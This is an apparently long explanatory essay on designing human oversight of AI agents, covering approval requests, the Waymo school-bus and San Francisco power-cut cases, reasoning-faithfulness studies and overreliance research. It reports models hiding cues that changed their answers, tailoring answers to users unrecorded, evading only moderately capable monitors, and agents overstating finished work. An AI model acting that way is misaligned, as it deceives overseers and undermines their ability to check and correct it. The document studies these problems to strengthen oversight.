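Mica Endsley described three levels of situation awareness: perception (knowing what is happening), comprehension (knowing what it means) and projection (knowing what is likely to happen next). These levels make a useful checklist for a request. "Errors are at 1.2%" covers only perception. To cover comprehension, the agent would add that the errors began just after a release and come only from the machines running it. To cover projection, it would add a forecast, such as 5% within half an hour. If the agent leaves out the last two, the engineer has to work them out while the service is failing.

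A poor request for the rollback would be: "Rollback of release 5.2 recommended, confidence 90%. Approve? Y/N." It covers none of the three levels. A good request has six parts, in this order:

| Part | What the network agent sends at 02:15 |
|---|---|
| Situation | Payment errors tripled to 1.2% at 02:10, four minutes after release 5.2. They will probably reach 5% by 02:40. |
| Question | Did release 5.2 change how the service stores customer records? If not, do you approve a rollback to 5.1? |
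| Evidence | Only machines running 5.2 show the errors. 18 of 24 similar rollbacks worked. Telemetry does not show changes to stored data, and the release notes do not mention any. |
| Options and consequences | Roll back: errors will probably stop within five minutes, but recent records become unreadable if their format changed. Switch off the new checkout page: no risk to records, but it helps only if that page is the cause. Wait: 6 failed payments a minute now, about 25 by 02:40. |
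| Deadline | 02:25, because moving customers to the standby site takes 15 minutes. |
| If no reply comes | Customers move to the read-only standby site at 02:25. No rollback without approval. |

The question comes second so that an engineer who reads only two lines can still answer it. The evidence notes what the agent cannot see, because the engineer is most likely to be able to supply that. The evidence should be brief, since a long explanation can persuade the reader even when it is wrong. The action the agent will take if nobody replies must be one the company has already permitted. Otherwise, the agent could gain new powers just by asking when nobody is free to answer.

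The agent asks about stored data and approval separately because the engineer may know that the data is unchanged but still object to the rollback for another reason. The message takes less than a minute to read. About six payments fail in that time, which is a small loss compared with making recent records unreadable.

Some robotaxis already send remote workers context along with a request for help. Motional wrote in its letter to Senator Markey that its car stops, describes the situation and proposes a plan, which the remote worker can approve or replace with another path. Zoox's remote workers can see what the car detects and what it plans to do next.

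### Closed and open questions

A system can ask a person a closed question, which has a fixed set of answers, or an open one, which the person can answer freely. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, by the car-safety specialist Koopman, treats answering each kind as a different job. Someone who answers "is that traffic light red or green?" is making a decision for the system. Someone who is asked, in effect, "what do I do now?" is responding to an incident, which may take open-ended problem-solving or a call to the emergency services. Waymo mostly tries to keep to the simpler job of answering closed questions. Its requests are often multiple-choice, according to a company statement in The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*.

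Closed questions are quick to answer, and software can process the answers without interpreting them. But they cover only the possibilities that the agent or its designers thought of. Suppose release 5.2 left stored data unchanged but replaced the security key that the service uses to reach its bank, and version 5.1 has only the old key. The engineer truthfully answers that stored data has not changed and approves the rollback, which stops every payment. If the agent had asked, "What else did this release change that telemetry would not show?", the engineer might have mentioned the key. But answering would have taken minutes instead of seconds, and the agent might have misread the reply.

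When the agent can name its doubt, a reasonable compromise is to ask a closed question about it and include "can't tell" and "something else" among the answers. Without "can't tell", a person who doesn't know the answer has to guess, and the agent then treats the guess as fact. The agent can save open questions for faults it does not recognise and for irreversible steps when there is time.

### The school bus in Austin

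The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining a case in which a car's automated driving system sent a closed question and received a wrong answer. The board released preliminary facts in March 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, which in Texas means drivers must stop. The road has two through-lanes in each direction, an eastbound turning lane and no divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

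An empty Waymo car heading east in the left through-lane was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed in the right eastbound lane, a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus crashed.

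The car had stopped correctly before it asked, so the reply turned a right action into a wrong one.

The question may have contributed, because it covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A worker would answer "No" if they thought the lights were off or if they thought the bus was a delivery van. The wording also left out that the car would drive on after a "No". A worker who knew this might have looked again, although the NTSB quotes only the question and the screen may have shown more.

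The worker's view is harder to assess because the NTSB has not described what this worker saw, though Waymo lets its remote workers watch and rewind live video. Vehicles in the near westbound lane passed between the Waymo car and the bus, and could have briefly hidden the bus's lights or stop arms. Seeing other drivers pass may also have led the worker to think the bus was not loading. Both explanations are guesses. A slow connection seems less likely, since Waymo reported in a letter to Senator Markey that the median one-way delay from its American centres is about 150 milliseconds, but a median does not rule out a bad connection that morning.

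The car could not determine from the one-word reply which of the two facts the worker was denying, or how sure the worker was. The NTSB has not said whether the worker could have answered "can't tell".

The car then accepted the reply, although the signals it had stopped for were still on. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, notes that the usual assurance that the computer rejects bad advice apparently did not hold for school buses. This is possibly because a car can check a suggested path for obstacles, but false information removes its reason for stopping. Nobody outside the investigation knows how confident the car's system was that it had stopped for a school bus. The car's question does not prove that this confidence was low, because Waymo's cars also ask for extra context when they could confidently proceed.

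The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, written before the NTSB released the preliminary facts, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean publication between early 2027 and early 2028.

Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, and the company had traced some of those cases to its software. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release deployed widely in September 2025 made some cars classify themselves as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so they drove on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this fault. It finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November, eight weeks before the Oltorf Street case, so either that case had a different cause or the update had not fully fixed the fault.

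On 6 November 2026, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened a recall query into the update because most of the reported incidents happened after it was complete. The agency is examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. School officials recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). NHTSA's notice does not mention remote workers, so the totals don't show how often a wrong reply from one was to blame.

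### Checking a reply before acting on it

An agent that obeys every reply will repeat the Austin error, but one that rejects every reply it disagrees with gains little from asking. This is because the most useful replies often contradict the agent's own evidence, as the engineer's knowledge of the database would have done in the rollback story. Koopman similarly argues that seeking an answer is a waste of time if no answer could change what the system does.

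The agent can instead combine the reply with its own estimate. Suppose a car is 90% sure that a school bus has active signals, and remote workers answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time. (Both figures are invented.) After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is:

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

This is far too high to drive past children when waiting takes only a few seconds. If the car had been 50% sure at first, the same "No" would have reduced the probability to 5%. If it had been 99% sure, the probability would still be 84%. The error rate also has to fit the situation. If a van is blocking the camera, the worker is wrong much more than 5% of the time, so a "No" should lower the probability less.

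When the reply conflicts with strong evidence, the agent should send a narrower question that includes that evidence. The car could send a close-up and ask, "Is the stop arm in this picture extended?" Ideally, the question should go to a different worker who hasn't seen the first answer. With the same 90% starting point and 5% error rate, a second independent "No" would reduce the probability that the arm is extended to 2.4%. If that is still too high next to a loading bus, the car can wait until the bus retracts its arms.

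The network agent can do the same. If the engineer answers that release 5.2 did not change stored data, but the release contains a script that rewrites the customer table, the agent should name the script and ask again before it rolls anything back.

A reply that tells the agent to hold back needs much less checking than one that permits something riskier. For example, an engineer who wrongly says that stored data has changed prolongs the service's errors, while one who wrongly says that it has not changed causes customers to lose access to their records.

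The agent should be able to refuse an unsafe instruction, but after refusing it should only wait, ask someone else or enter the fallback state. It must not use a refusal to carry out an action that a human has rejected or to ignore an order to stop.

The robotaxi companies' 2026 letters to Senator Markey, published with Interiano's, describe what their vehicles should do with bad advice and missing replies:

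| Company | If advice seems unsafe | If no reply comes or the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Follows it only if and when it can do so safely | Carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| May Mobility | Rejects, adjusts or delays it | Not stated |
| Motional | Does not proceed | Moves to or keeps a safe position and stops |
| Nuro | Overrides it | Enters a safe state |
| Tesla | Limits speed and acceleration, and checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands | Not stated |
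| Waymo | Rejects or delays it | Keeps driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over |
| Zoox | Does not act on it | Can pull over without help |

The letters describe how the companies designed their vehicles, but none includes figures for how often a vehicle rejected advice or how often the rejection was correct. Most of the examples in the letters involve physical hazards. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, and Motional's example is an object in the planned path. In every software release cycle, Waymo tests that its cars refuse unsafe paths. A false statement about a bus is harder to catch, because the road past the bus may be clear. Zoox writes in its letter that its vehicles should not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but doesn't explain how they would detect the conflict.

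### Late and missing replies

Replies often arrive after the agent no longer needs them. Waymo's remote workers answer within seconds on average, but in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question before they do. The agent should therefore cancel each question it resolves, and attach an identifier and an expiry time to those it leaves open. May Mobility's software, for example, blocks expired commands.

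The expiry time should depend on how fast the facts can change. The answer to whether release 5.2 changed stored data will be the same tomorrow, but a bus driver can switch on the lights a second after a remote worker truthfully answers "No". Permission can expire even when the facts have not changed. If the engineer approves the rollback at 02:40, after the agent has moved customers to the standby site, the agent should describe the new situation and ask again. It should also ask again if the reply is ambiguous, such as "ok" in answer to two questions.

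If the deadline passes without a reply, the agent enters the fallback state that its designers chose. That state needs to suit the location as well as the fault. In early 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to get in and drive the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Stopping is usually the safe choice for a car, but a car stopped in front of an ambulance can endanger someone else. While it waits, the agent should therefore keep checking that its fallback state is safe and keep trying to reach a person.

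### Taking over after a long run

A request for guidance concerns one decision, but sometimes a person has to take over the whole job. Suppose the network agent has spent six hours moving a service to new machines. It has finished 26 of 40 steps when step 27 fails twice, and it calls the engineer. The log contains 210 changes, which would take 35 minutes to read at ten seconds each. Most no longer matter because later changes replaced them.

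The engineer needs a short account of where things stand:

- **The goal and its limits:** move the service by Friday, with no more than two minutes of interruption.
- **What is different from normal:** half of the customers are on the new machines, and two temporary firewall rules are in force.
- **What has failed:** copying the order history stopped twice at the same record.
- **What the agent has assumed:** that nobody is changing the old database in the meantime.
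- **What will happen if nobody acts:** the firewall rules expire at 04:10 and cut off the new machines.

The last item is easy to leave out because it has not happened yet. A log records past actions, so it would show when the agent created the rules but might not show that they are about to expire.

The agent and engineer also have to agree on who is in control. Otherwise the engineer may delete a temporary traffic rule, thinking it is a mistake, and the agent may put it back because it is still trying to finish the move. Before handing over control, the agent should finish or undo the step in progress and stop making changes. The engineer then reads the account and confirms the takeover, and the software withdraws the agent's permission to act until the engineer returns it.

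Tesla's rules for direct remote driving follow a similar order. A worker can start only when the car is stationary and the system has checked the connection and the car's condition. Koopman lists five steps for safe remote help, whether or not the helper takes direct control. The system detects the problem and reduces the risk, calls for help, reaches someone with the right skills, gives that person time to understand the situation, and makes sure they have the authority to act. A company can easily neglect to give the helper enough time to understand the situation, because that time looks like delay.

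The agent can provide some of that time by calling early, much as Bainbridge's plant operators gained time by arriving before their shifts. If the network agent has information at step 20 that step 27 often needs a person, it can send its account then instead of waiting for the failure.

When the engineer returns control, the agent needs a handover too. The engineer may have typed commands that the agent did not record, or agreed on something with a colleague by phone. The agent should take new readings, list how they differ from the last system state it knew, and ask about any differences it cannot explain before it continues.

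### Plans that both sides can edit

A written account starts to go out of date as soon as someone acts on it. The engineer and agent can instead keep one plan that both can read and edit throughout the job, so whoever takes over finds the current version.

Wang and Lu, in *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, a conceptual paper from Microsoft Research Asia, call such a plan a process. Many agents make plans internally, where users cannot easily inspect or change them, and a log shows only what the agent did. A process stays available throughout the work, and both the human and the agent can edit it. It has five parts, shown here for the move to new machines:

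| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem space | Goals, assumptions and limits | Finish by Friday, with at most two minutes of interruption |
| Workflow | Steps, their order and what depends on what | Copy the database before redirecting customers |
| Operations | Available actions and tools | Copy, restart and reroute |
| Environment | Shared material and its current state | 26 steps finished, two temporary firewall rules in force |
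| Reflection | Checks on progress and reasons for changing the plan | Step 27 failed twice at the same record |

Wang and Lu distinguish three kinds of change to a process. Reframing changes the goal or assumptions, reorganization changes the steps or their order, and reorientation changes which part of the work gets attention now. They want the human and agent to shape the plan together, and their examples come from fields such as software engineering, research and design, where people can usually discard a bad edit. On a live network, a bad edit may interrupt service before anyone notices it, so the agent's permission to change the plan should depend on the kind of change.

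The network agent could reasonably switch to another unfinished step without asking. It could also reorder steps, as long as it reports the change and the new order does not avoid an approval gate. But it should need a person's approval to change the goal or limits, such as raising the permitted interruption from two minutes to ten.

An approval should also apply only to the version of the plan that the person saw. Suppose the engineer approved deleting the old database at step 38 because a backup came at step 37. If the agent later moves the backup to step 39, the list still shows the deletion as approved, even though the backup no longer comes first. The software should cancel the approval whenever a step it depends on changes, and the agent should ask again.

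## Explaining the agent's reasoning to the person who decides

Software can make sure that an approval covers only the plan the engineer saw, but the engineer still has to judge whether the plan is good. Agents usually send an explanation to help. It can describe the planned action, the evidence for it, why the agent chose it over another option, and what would change that choice. Each of these helps with a different decision.

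Suppose the network agent detects thousands of failed log-ins and wants to block the addresses they come from. Firewall changes have an approval gate, so it sends the engineer this request:

| Part | What the network agent sends | What it helps the engineer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Planned action | Refuse all connections from this range of 256 addresses, with no end date. | Whether to allow exactly this change, or a narrower or shorter one |
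| Evidence | 9,000 failed log-ins in the past hour from 40 of these addresses. No successful log-in from any of the 256 in the past 30 days. | Whether the problem is real |
| Reason for this option | Blocking only the 40 would not last, because 12 of them first appeared in the past ten minutes. Slowing down all log-ins would affect 20,000 customers. | Whether another option would be better |
| What would change the choice | A customer or supplier that needs one of these addresses. | Whether to stop or alter the change because of something the agent doesn't know |

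When the engineer reads the last row, she remembers that a supplier's accounting system connects from one of these addresses once a quarter. The agent's evidence was true but covered only 30 days. The engineer approves the block with an exception for that address. Without the last row, she could have confirmed every number in the request and still cut off the supplier.

The engineer can check the planned action against the firewall and the evidence against the logs. The agent's stated reason for preferring one option to another is the hardest part to check, because there is no independent record to compare it with.

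### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A faithful explanation states the factors that produced the agent's choice. Suppose the agent blocked whole ranges because a manager had argued for it in a chat message, and would otherwise have blocked only the 40 addresses. If the agent mentions only the attacker's changing addresses, its explanation is unfaithful, even though every statement in it is true. An engineer who knew about the message could ask whether the manager had considered suppliers.

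Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a cue and checking whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. All 12 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The test had four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes it.
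3. Keep only the cases in which the model changed its answer to the one in the hint.
4. Check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Young adapted the hints from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length does not indicate openness.

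The newer test covered 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed a model's answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged an answer key that someone had obtained without permission 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had given the same answer before 35.5% of the time. This is a concern for the network agent because it often reads senior colleagues' opinions and its own earlier decisions, which resemble the two kinds of hint that the models acknowledged less often.

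When Young ran DeepSeek-R1 again, it acknowledged 74.8% of the hints, compared with Anthropic's figure of 39%, but this does not mean that faithfulness has roughly doubled since 2025. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Judging the same cases by a second method also raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68.3% to 98.9%. A supplier's claim that its model is "90% faithful" therefore means very little unless the supplier also describes the hints and the judging method.

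Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody plants a cue. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that, on ordinary test questions, reasoning models were more faithful than other models but not entirely faithful.

### Influences that arrive through tools

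In these tests, the hint was part of the question. But an agent gets most of its information from tools, which return logs, documents and messages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it makes a difference if the hint comes from a tool instead, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*.

The researchers wrote 100 scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and added evidence of which side the user favoured. They put this evidence, in identical wording, in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. When an answer took the user's side, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the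 user.

All 15 open-weight models recorded this decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in a user message, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when the evidence was raw material.

Better instructions did not reliably fix this. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer. They measured the share of all answers that followed the preference without recording the decision. The gap in this share between tool results and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven models where it narrowed, this was mostly because they became less open about what the user had written. Telling the models that a system would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at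 most 7 points.

Having a second model read the transcript also helped only moderately. GPT-5.6-Luna detected tailored answers with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73. Giving it the reasoning as well as the answer improved detection slightly when the preference was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the preference came through a tool. With a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, access to the reasoning improved detection slightly in both cases.

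The scenarios were mostly matters of opinion, and the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves, so the size of the gap may differ for an agent diagnosing a fault. But the network agent learns almost everything through tools, and the gap was in the same direction in every model.

A company can rely less on the agent's account by having software list every message and document the agent read before making its proposal. The list shows only what could have influenced the agent. To find out what did, the company can run the planted-cue test in reverse by removing the manager's message and asking for a proposal again. If the agent blocks the whole range in five runs with the message and only the 40 addresses in five runs without it, the message probably mattered. This is practical for a proposal that hasn't yet changed anything, but probably not when someone has to decide quickly at three in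 the morning.

### Final messages and reports of finished work

An engineer normally reads the agent's final message, which may leave out something in its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the reasoning with the answer in 10,506 cases from the same hint experiments. The hint was mentioned only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time, but in none of its 819 answers.

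These figures do not show that the models were hiding anything. The models were told to select one answer, so they had little reason to describe what had influenced them. Young also searched for keywords, and common ones such as "source" and "pattern" are more likely to appear by chance in long reasoning than in a short answer. The safer conclusion is that a final message is not a summary of the reasoning. If a company wants the engineer to know about the manager's chat message, the request needs a field where the agent lists the outside opinions and instructions it relied on.

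Reports of finished work have the same weakness, because the agent chooses what to include. Agents also tend to overrate their own work. Suppose the network agent reports after the firewall change, "Attack blocked, no customers affected." It may have checked only that the failed log-ins stopped. Separate software can count failed log-ins before and after the change, and list any address from which log-ins used to succeed and now fail. The engineer should see those measurements beside the report, and the agent should be unable to edit them.

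### How explanations affect people's decisions

Even a faithful explanation can lead a person to a worse decision. Overreliance means accepting an agent's output when it is wrong. If an engineer approves six of an agent's ten bad proposals, the overreliance rate is 60%. Many researchers expected explanations to reduce overreliance, because a person who sees bad reasoning should reject the conclusion.

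Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 people recruited online. They judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short argument for an answer.

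On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88%. The 89% is an example of complementarity, in which a human-AI team does better than either the human or the AI alone. Complementarity appeared on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly increase it on any.

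The averages combined two opposite effects. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. They made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was correct. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, which may have taught people to rely on it less.

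The researchers also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with uncertain recommendations less often, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, got a more encouraging result by varying how much work an explanation saved. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

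On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest, 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, because following a line is much quicker than solving such a maze. People given the same path in words ("left, up, right") did no better than people given no explanation. The written path took far more effort to check.

The explanation that made mistakes easiest to see coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit, but with so few people, the true rate may well be above zero. In another of the studies, raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and that overreliance is avoidable.

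These explanations always reported the agent's reasoning accurately, and when a recommendation was wrong, the explanation always contained a visible error. The network agent's explanations can lack such an error even when its recommendation is wrong. Every reason it gave for the proposed block was true, but the block would have cut off the supplier.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that both sets of results occur because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it makes the answer easier for the person to verify. A path through a maze does this. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the AI's verdict is right.

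Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier research by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. It did in only five, and in all five the team did better than either the person or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. Fok and Weld knew how each study had turned out when they sorted the results, which may have biased the sorting. The five successes also involved mazes or questions with definite answers, which are easier to check than most operational decisions.

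A simple calculation shows when checking saves time. Suppose the engineer needs s minutes to solve a problem alone and v minutes to check the agent's answer, and the agent is right with probability a. An engineer who checks first and starts again whenever the answer is wrong takes, on average:

v + (1 − a)s

This is less than s only if v < as. For a problem that takes 20 minutes alone and an agent that is right 80% of the time, checking must take less than 16 minutes. A two-minute check brings the average down to 6 minutes, while an 18-minute check raises it to 22. (This assumes that the check never gives the wrong result.)

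The engineer can also approve without checking, which is tempting when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. The log records that approval the same way as a careful one.

An explanation may let a person check one claim but not another. Fok and Weld point out that a valid path proves that an exit can be reached, but if the path is invalid, the exit may still be reachable. If the question were which exit is nearest, a path to one exit would not be enough, and they predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each. Similarly, the engineer can confirm from the logs that 40 addresses attacked the service, but to judge whether the agent is right to prefer blocking all 256, they need to see what each alternative would do.

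Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than being able to check the answer. A path that works will get a person out of the maze even if the AI found the exit some other way. This is convincing when the check covers everything that matters, but when an agent selects the evidence, the engineer can confirm each item without learning what the agent left out. Faithful explanations are also useful after the decision, because if the manager's message caused the wide block, the company needs to know that to prevent another.

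### When there is no time to check

Suppose the attack will overload the log-in service in 90 seconds, and checking the block against all customer and supplier records takes five minutes. The engineer can't confirm in time that the block is right, but the agent's explanation can still make approving it feel justified.

The engineer may have time for a partial check. The agent has said it would choose differently if a supplier used one of the addresses, and searching a list of suppliers' addresses might take ten seconds. The search won't catch every mistake, but it tests for the one most likely to matter, provided somebody has kept the list up to date.

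If even that is impossible, the engineer should rely on past results instead of the explanation. Fok and Weld call this strategy-graded reliance, in which a person follows the AI when it is more likely to be right than they are and otherwise rejects its advice. If 45 of the agent's last 50 emergency blocks were right, and engineers deciding in 90 seconds were right in 30 of 50 similar cases, the engineer should approve the block. Approving it would still be a sensible decision even if this block turned out to be wrong.

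But an engineer who follows this rule will approve every such request, so the approval step only adds delay. The company would do better to permit a smaller action in advance, such as the temporary block described earlier, and have the engineer spend the five minutes checking it while it is in force, because the attack leaves no time to check beforehand.

More time doesn't help when the agent makes a forecast that nobody can check yet, such as whether the attacker will return next week. Many of the studies used a task of this kind, predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend. For such forecasts, the agent should report how often similar ones came true and keep its arguments short.

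### Command previews, judging first and explanations on demand

A company can make checking easier by showing the exact command and its effects beside the agent's explanation. Separate software should produce this preview, because the agent might describe a different change from the one it is about to make. For the firewall rule, the software could replay the past 120 days of connections and list those the rule would have refused. The result might be "9,000 failed log-ins and one successful connection, from a supplier". The engineer would then see the problem without having to remember the supplier. However, the preview can show only effects that the software can simulate, and 120 days of records could miss a supplier that connects once a year.

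Another remedy is to have the engineer make a judgment before seeing the agent's. This prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, an earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues found that similar measures, such as making people wait before seeing the AI's explanation, reduced overreliance but also made people follow correct advice less often. Participants also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that picks the design its engineers prefer may choose badly.

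Judging first is also slow. Bansal and colleagues note that it may remove any gain in speed, because the person solves the whole problem before getting help. In their tasks, that would take about 17 seconds for a review and a minute for a logic question. A firewall change takes much longer to work out alone.

To take less of the engineer's time, the agent can ask for only the part of the judgment that depends on the engineer's own knowledge. For example, it could ask, "Does anyone outside the company need to connect from this range?" If it asks before showing its proposal, the proposal can't influence the answer.

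The last remedy is to show a short account and let the engineer open more details. Two of the five successful results in Fok and Weld's list used interactive explanations. But these often take more time and effort, and Fok and Weld warn that they can reinforce a person's biases. An engineer who is already convinced is also unlikely to open the details that would change their mind.

The table shows the estimated time each remedy adds for the network agent's 12 firewall changes a month. The times are invented but plausible, and a company should measure its own.

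| Remedy | Added time per request | Added time per month |
|---|---|---|
| Exact command and simulated effects | 30 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Full judgment before seeing the proposal | 4 minutes | 48 minutes |
| One question before seeing the proposal | 20 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Details on demand, opened for one request in four | 2 minutes when opened | 6 minutes |

On these figures, the preview and the single question are worth using for every firewall change, since together they take ten minutes a month. Asking for a full judgment makes more sense for rare, irreversible actions that can wait, especially because people tire of repeated approvals. The agent's longer reasoning and the list of documents it read can be shown on request, but the exact command, its effects and what would change the agent's choice should be visible without a click.

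## Keeping enough attentive and skilled people available

Reviewing a command preview and answering one good question takes an engineer only ten minutes a month, but it helps only if someone is free when the request arrives and is still alert and practised enough to notice a problem in it. A company with one network agent can mostly rely on an on-call rota to have someone free, but a company with thousands of cars has to calculate how many people it needs.

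### How many people a fleet needs

The number of people needed depends partly on how often the agents ask for help. All seven driverless-vehicle companies refused to give this figure to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, so the rate here is invented. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks one question every two hours, and each question takes a person one minute. The fleet then sends 1,500 requests an hour, enough to keep 25 people busy. Waymo has about 70 people on duty for a fleet of that size, so about 45 would be free on average and a car would get an answer almost at once.

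Suppose a storm or a power cut quadruples the cars' requests to 6,000 an hour. The 70 people can answer only 4,200, so the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour. If they answer in order of arrival, a request sent at the end of the first hour waits about 26 minutes. Even if the rate then immediately returns to normal, clearing the backlog takes another 40 minutes.

These figures are optimistic. Waymo notes that its 70 workers include the event response team, and that team would have other work during a major incident. A worker looking at a chaotic street may need 90 seconds instead of 60, which would cut capacity to 2,800 an hour and make the backlog grow by 3,200.

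### Why the average misleads

When cars request help for unrelated reasons, the number of requests per minute stays fairly steady. At 1,500 requests an hour, the average is 25 a minute, and random variation would leave most minutes with between about 15 and 35. There would practically never be more than 70 in a minute. A manager who looked only at ordinary days could reasonably conclude that 70 people are too many.

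Requests do not average out when many cars need guidance for the same reason. Suppose 800 of the 3,000 cars are in a city that has lost power and each sends a request every ten minutes, while the other 2,200 send requests at their usual rate. The 800 send 4,800 requests an hour and the rest send 1,100, for a total of 5,900. Trouble in one city, affecting about a quarter of the fleet, can therefore cause nearly all of the fourfold surge. If this happens for five hours a year, it raises the yearly average by less than 0.2%.

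Improving the cars can make the surge harder to handle. In a letter to Senator Markey, published with Interiano's, Waymo said that its cars request help less often per mile than they used to and that staffing will change accordingly. Suppose the ordinary rate falls to one request per car every eight hours. Six or seven people could then answer every request, and a company might keep 20 on duty to be safe. But if the cars still request help at every dark traffic light, the same power cut produces about 5,100 requests an hour, and 20 people can answer only 1,200.

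The network agent has this problem on a smaller scale. If a shared storage system fails and causes errors in 30 services, the agent might send 30 requests within a few minutes. An engineer who spends three minutes on each would need an hour and a half to answer them, although a single answer would cover them all.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but they sometimes also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company set up these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but confirmation requests spiked, and the resulting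 backlog left some cars waiting at intersections for replies.

The table combines Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator with the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Traffic lights begin to go dark. Waymo reports no notable problems in the first hours. |
| 14:20 | The first fire crew to reach the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic, and firefighters have to move it. |
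| About 15:00 | Waymo begins returning some cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume. |
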